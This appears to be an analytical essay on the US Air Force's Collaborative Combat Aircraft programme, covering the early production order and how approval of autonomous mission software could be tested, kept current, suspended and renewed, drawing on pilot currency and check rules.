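The contracts cover at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. In February, the Air Force planned to choose the aircraft and the mission software together by the end of the year (FlightGlobal, 2026). Instead, it ordered both the General Atomics and Anduril aircraft four months early, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *Air Force Goes Split Buy* (2026) attributed to their maturity.

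The case for moving early is that factories need years to build a fleet, and the Air Force can keep testing in the meantime. It bought the mission software separately, so it can replace a poor program without replacing the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* calls this "software sold separately". According to Airforce Technology, three companies hold options to supply the software, and part of the arrangement links payment to how well the software suits operations and to feedback from users. Buying two types of aircraft also protects the service if one has a serious fault.

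Colonel Alec Spencer, who directs an Air Force office at Eglin, said in Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* (2026) that "missionized outcomes" had replaced cost, schedule and performance as the metrics that matter. His view supports mission tests, but it also makes it harder to justify ordering production before the first large exercise.

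The case against ordering early is that some discoveries will require changes to the aircraft as well as the software. Emerald Flag might show that a CCA needs another radio, a better radar or more range. If the Air Force had to spend $3 million on each of 40 aircraft it had already received, the total would be $120 million, about a tenth of the roughly $1.15 billion the Pentagon has requested for the programme for 2027. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from GAO, Congress's auditor, argues that requiring mature technology first could help the Pentagon deliver weapons faster. Its argument concerns weapons programmes in general, but it challenges the assumption that ordering early always saves time.

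The early order is easier to defend for the airframes than for the software that has to do a pilot's job. The airframes had flown for months, and engineers know how to test them. In June the Air Force had barely begun to test the software in missions, and it does not expect to choose a main supplier until summer 2027. It can still delay fielding if the software does badly, because a production contract does not authorize combat use. But by then it will have a growing number of finished aircraft and strong reasons to start using them.

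## Keeping approval valid in service

A pilot's permission to fly a military aircraft expires. For example, an F-35A pilot who has not landed the jet for more than a year must return to a formal training course. An autonomous aircraft also needs rules for when its approval expires, but software loses competence for different reasons than people do.

### How pilots stay qualified

The U.S. Air Force's *F-35A—Aircrew Training* (2022) gives each skill a "currency", the longest a pilot may go without using it. For landings, an inexperienced pilot has 30 days and an experienced one has 45. After that, the pilot may land only in order to regain currency, and the remedy gets more demanding as time passes. For an inexperienced pilot, the steps are:

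| Days since the last landing | What the pilot must do |
|---|---|
| 31–90 | Land by day under supervision |
| 91–135 | Also practise emergencies in a simulator with an instructor |
| 136–210 | Also pass open-book and closed-book instrument exams |
| 211 to 12 months | Complete a requalification programme |
| More than 12 months | Take the formal course for pilots converting to the aircraft |

An inexperienced pilot's currency lasts 60 days for weapons delivery, 120 for night flying and 180 for air refuelling. A pilot who is overdue on refuelling or weapons delivery also loses combat-ready status.

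Pilots must pass periodic checks as well. Under the U.S. Air Force's manual on evaluating aircrew, *AFMAN11-202V2* (2021), a check expires at the end of the 17th month after the month in which the pilot passed it. Examiners can also test a pilot without notice. A failing grade in a critical area, such as safety or airmanship, fails the whole check, even if the pilot does well in every other area.

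A pilot who fails a test flies under supervision until passing a retest. The retest is due within about three months, and a different examiner should give it. A commander can also withdraw a qualification without a test, for example after a lapse serious enough to cast doubt on the pilot's decision-making.

### Software that changes overnight

The currency rules exist because pilots lose skills they don't use. A frozen program will land an aircraft after a year in a hangar just as it did before, if its sensors still work. Its competence changes when somebody modifies it, so an authority needs to track software versions as well as elapsed time.

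Colonel Helfrich said the CCA programme was being set up to "integrate with the operator every single day", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. If that meant a new software version every night, there would be more than 500 versions before a pilot's check expired.

After a change, engineers do regression testing, rerunning the tests that the old version passed to see whether the new one has broken anything. If an update improves a CCA's tactics against enemy fighters, the team still retests formation flying, lost radio links and the return to base. It should compare the versions scenario by scenario rather than by total score.

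A team can do this overnight in simulators but not in aircraft. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes 299 missions without a failure, or 598 hours if each mission lasts two hours. Fifty simulators running in real time could finish in 12 hours. Four aircraft, each flying two missions a day, would take more than five weeks, and nightly updates would have replaced the version under test more than 30 times by then.

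Faults in the simulator therefore matter a great deal. The F-35A's full mission simulator reproduces the flight controls incorrectly if a pilot tries to land too fast, and the training manual forbids such landings in it. A team running thousands of automated landings would need to know about every fault like this and either exclude the affected tests or fly them in a real aircraft.

Developers can also tune software to pass a fixed set of tests, even without meaning to. The Air Force guards against a similar problem in its written exams for aircrew by requiring units that keep prepared exams to change at least half the questions every year. Software testers could do the same with their scenarios, while keeping some old ones for comparison.

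Even a good set of tests will miss some faults. If each update has a 1 percent chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests miss, the chance that at least one of 100 updates will do so is 63 percent. Developers can reasonably build a new version every night, but a service has good reason to send far fewer to its squadrons.

### Building each change and then licensing it

Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses say each design change takes a "double effort". Engineers have to make the change work. The changed design then needs a new licence, possibly with different limits, because the change may have invalidated the arguments for the old one.

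The reconnaissance drone from the discussion of staged licences shows how this happens. Its routes kept 50 metres from any obstacle, which left a margin of 35 metres after allowing 10 for straying off the route and 5 for errors in its estimated position. Suppose the developer updates the route planner to allow shorter routes that pass 30 metres from obstacles. With the same allowances, the margin would be 15 metres. But the shorter routes have sharper turns, and if the drone strays 18 metres in those turns, the real margin is 7 metres.

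If a change to a drone alters the routes it flies, the evidence about how well it holds its route is out of date, even if the code that keeps it on course is the same. Rerunning the old tracking tests would not reveal the problem, because they used the old routes. An engineer can look for outdated evidence by going through the assurance case claim by claim and checking whether each piece of evidence depended on the part that changed.

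Relicensing also encourages large, infrequent updates. If it takes a month regardless of the size of the change, releasing 12 changes one at a time requires a year of relicensing, while releasing them together requires a month. But engineers will then find it harder to tell which change caused a failure, and users will wait longer for urgent fixes.

Tate and colleagues hoped that a better theory of how to combine evidence would reduce the repeated work. In 2016 they wrote that cheap, quick regression tests for dependability, and the accompanying licensing arguments, still needed research.

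### A government-owned interface

The other way to reduce the work is to separate safety-critical code from the rest, so that engineers can change one without reopening the approval of the other. The Air Force does this in CCAs with the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard for connecting mission autonomy to flight autonomy. Any mission program that meets the standard should work with any aircraft that meets it. The standard has existed since at least 2024, according to Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy*.

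The clearest demonstration came on 24 February 2026, when Anduril's YFQ-44A took off and flew to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over and flew a series of test manoeuvres. The aircraft then switched in flight to Anduril's program, Lattice, which repeated the manoeuvres. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) reported a similar switch between Hivemind and a government-owned program on another drone, General Atomics' MQ-20.

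These flights show that the interface works but are weak evidence that either program can do a pilot's job. In a statement carried in ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril* (2026), Anduril itself describes integration as the step that makes detailed mission testing possible.

In June 2026, the U.S. Air Force gave mission software contracts to six companies: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. It funded Anduril, Collins and Shield AI for the first of two six-month competitive phases that will decide the main supplier. After that, it can still buy licences from any of the six during the six-year contract. All six must keep their software compliant with A-GRA throughout.

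Under this arrangement, three programs, two types of aircraft and an update every three months would produce 24 combinations to approve each year. The number could grow because the Air Force has agreed on a common baseline, including the reference architecture, with the Navy, the Marine Corps and Special Operations Command, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026). The software may then move easily between services, but each service certifies its own aircraft, so the approval may not transfer.

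Estimates of how long a swap takes vary with the work they include. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, an online overview of the standard, gives "hours rather than months". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, a Shield AI executive says that putting Hivemind on a new type of aircraft takes weeks. The shorter figure probably describes software that engineers have already adapted to both aircraft. Neither figure seems to include testing whether the new combination of software and aircraft can fight.

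### What a swap leaves valid

According to the same magazine article, Shield AI and Collins can update their programs without worrying about the aircraft's safety, because its flight software is already settled. This holds only if the flight software rejects or corrects dangerous commands, including ones that arrive late or contradict each other, and the mission software cannot take processor time or memory that the flight software needs. Both programs must also interpret data the same way. If one company's software treats an altitude as height above sea level and another's treats it as height above the ground, a correctly formatted command could send the aircraft into a hill.

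The flight software was also less settled than the article suggests. Six weeks after Anduril's demonstration, an autopilot fault caused the YFQ-42A crash. Because the flight software was separate from the mission software, investigators did not have to treat all the mission code as a possible cause. But General Atomics then changed the flight software, and any earlier test of mission software on that aircraft had relied on the old version.

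If the separation holds, replacing one mission program with another affects the evidence roughly as follows:

| Evidence about | After the swap | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe and engine | Remains valid | Whether the new program manoeuvres harder and wears them out sooner |
| Flight autonomy | Mostly remains valid | How it handles the new program's commands, including bad ones |
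| Safety monitors | Remains valid for the hazards they cover | How often they now have to step in |
| Mission competence | Reopens | Nearly everything |
| Teaming with pilots | Reopens | Whether pilots can predict, direct and trust the new program |

A proof that a monitor keeps the aircraft above the ground does not depend on how the mission software works, so it still holds after that software is replaced. The accident rate may change, however. If the old program headed for the ground once in 1,000 flight hours and the new one does so once in 100, the aircraft will crash ten times as often, even with the same monitor.

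An Air Force pilot who flies several types of aircraft can pass the instrument check in one type and have it count for the others, but has to pass the basic check, and the mission check where one applies, in each type. Some evidence about a mission program could similarly carry over from one type of CCA to another, such as tests of whether it stays within airspace boundaries. Each type would still need its own tests of whether the program's tactics suit that aircraft's speed, sensors and weapons.

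Teaming may be the easiest part to neglect, because an update can improve the software and still make the formation work less well together. For example, pilots may have learned that their CCA always breaks left when they order an attack, so they turn right. A new version that chooses the better side each time will sometimes turn toward them. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, expects the service to learn how such changes affect the pilot leading the CCAs and how to train for them. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Experimental Operations Unit, would like to ask a language model why the mission software did what it did. That could help pilots, but they would have to check the model's explanations against the flight records, because a plausible explanation can be wrong.

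Each combat F-35A squadron already publishes a monthly list of its pilots' special qualifications. It could publish a similar list for software, showing which tasks each version may perform, on which aircraft and with which pilots.

### Updating a few aircraft first

A-GRA's supporters also want to send new tactics to every uncrewed aircraft at the same time. That could be very valuable in a war, but any new fault would reach every aircraft too.

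The alternative is to update a few aircraft first. If a fault appears about once in 200 flight hours, five aircraft flying 10 hours a week each would need 12 weeks to have a 95 percent chance of revealing it. If the Air Force updated 150 aircraft at once, the fault would probably appear seven or eight times in the first week, possibly over enemy territory. A service could wait 12 weeks for a small improvement in formation flying, but probably not for a fix to software that the enemy had learned to defeat.

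Updating a few aircraft first also leaves a squadron with two software versions for a while, so its pilots have to remember how each aircraft will behave. Keeping each formation on a single version would help.

### Software that keeps learning

So far, engineers have decided when the software changes, but a system that learns in service changes by itself as it gains experience. Tate and colleagues argue that testing such a system may never end. In 2016 they concluded that existing methods were not good enough to support fielding one.

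One option is to freeze the software before it enters service, as the first issue of the draft civil standard will require. Engineers use data recorded by the aircraft to train a new version on the ground, then test it before release. The evidence for approval then applies to every copy, but an enemy can exploit a known mistake until the next release.

Recertifying at intervals lets the software adapt between tests, which is useful if conditions vary a lot from base to base. But if 100 aircraft learn separately, they could come to differ as much as 100 pilots do, and a good result for one would reveal little about the others. Giving each aircraft 299 simulated missions would take 29,900 missions per round, and between tests nobody would know how an aircraft had changed. Tate and colleagues suggest that some tests could follow particular events instead of a calendar.

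Continuous monitoring against a normative oracle should let the authority recall a worsening aircraft sooner, but detecting the decline still takes time. If bad decisions rose from 2 percent to 4 percent, the authority would need to score roughly 500 decisions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level. At 20 decisions a flight, that would take 25 flights, during which the aircraft would make about 20 bad decisions. The authority also has to know which decisions were bad, and in combat it may never find out whether a radar contact that a CCA ignored was an enemy.

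Freezing the software is the best choice at present where it can crash an aircraft or help aim a weapon, with monitoring to show when the frozen version is no longer good enough. Learning in flight is easier to justify where the possible harm is small and engineers can set fixed bounds. For example, an aircraft could learn how much fuel its engine burns if its fuel calculations never used a burn rate below the one engineers had measured.

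### When the enemy changes

An approval can also become worthless when nobody has changed the software at all. Imagine that a CCA succeeded in 90 percent of its test engagements. The enemy then introduces a jammer that cuts the CCA's success rate to 50 percent wherever it appears. If *x* is the share of engagements with the jammer, the overall success rate is:

0.9(1 − *x*) + 0.5*x* = 0.9 − 0.4*x*

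When the jammer appears in 40 percent of engagements, the rate is 74 percent. If the authority requires at least 80 percent, the approval should lapse once the jammer appears in more than a quarter of engagements.

Regression tests would not detect this, because they check whether the software can still do what it used to do. Somebody has to write new tests from intelligence about the enemy. The Air Force does something similar for its pilots, reviewing their training annually and issuing new requirements each fiscal year. Software could follow the same cycle, with an extra review whenever an enemy does something the tests did not include.

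In wartime, a commander may have to choose between an approved version that the enemy can beat and a new one that has had only one night of simulated tests. The new version may well be the better risk, but someone should take responsibility for choosing it, and the permission should be temporary. Air Force pilot training has a good rule for this. When a commander waives an F-35A training requirement, the waiver expires 90 days after that commander leaves, unless the successor renews it, because waivers are "the expression of a specific commander accepting risk".

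### Suspending and renewing permission

The Air Force does not appear to have published rules for suspending a CCA's mission software. Its rules for pilots suggest what these might include:

| What has happened | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The aircraft is carrying a version that nobody approved | Ground it until the versions match |
| The approval has passed its expiry date | Allow only supervised flights until the software passes a new check |
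| Safety monitors are stepping in more often than they did in testing | Suspend the task during which it happens |
| The enemy is using something that the tests left out | Stop missions against that threat, unless a named commander accepts the risk |
| An aircraft has crashed and the software may be responsible | Ground every aircraft with that version until investigators can rule it out or limit the danger |

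The authority should set a number for the third row before the aircraft enters service. If testing predicts one intervention in 50 flight hours, an aircraft will average two in 100 hours, and the chance of six or more is under 2 percent, so six would be a sensible trigger. But if the true rate had tripled, one aircraft would reach six in 100 hours only 55 percent of the time. Pooling the records of ten aircraft with the same software would make a change that large almost impossible to miss.

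A pilot who fails a basic or mission check normally loses qualification only in that type of aircraft, unless the examiner thinks the weakness would show up in others. The suspension of a mission program could be limited in the same way. If a program fails on the FQ-42A because of the code that adapts it to that aircraft, the FQ-44A could keep flying with it, but the Air Force would have to suspend the program on both aircraft if the fault were in the tactics they share.

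Grounding a fleet affects pilots and software differently. After an Air National Guard F-15C crashed, the Air Force grounded its older F-15s, and their pilots went about two months without flying. Air Force Magazine reported that Air Combat Command expected to need at least two to three months to get most of them back to their previous status, starting with a small group of very experienced instructors who were still current for landings. Software would be ready the day its suspension ended, but the pilots who lead the CCAs would be out of practice at working with them.

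The Air Force could also avoid some of the grounding by loading another company's program, which is one of the best arguments for having six vendors. This would work only if the service had kept the spare program's approval current on the same aircraft and trained pilots to use it. The service would have to pay for that duplicate work even though the spare program might never be used on a mission.

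Before lifting a suspension, the authority needs evidence that the repair worked. A pilot who fails a check has to bring each failed area up to standard, and an examiner can usually assume that practising instrument approaches has not weakened the pilot's formation flying. That assumption is unsafe for a retrained neural network, so it should go through the whole set of regression tests again, and through new tests of the fault that caused the suspension. People who did not write the repair should choose the new tests, for the same reason that the Air Force prefers a different examiner for a pilot's second attempt.
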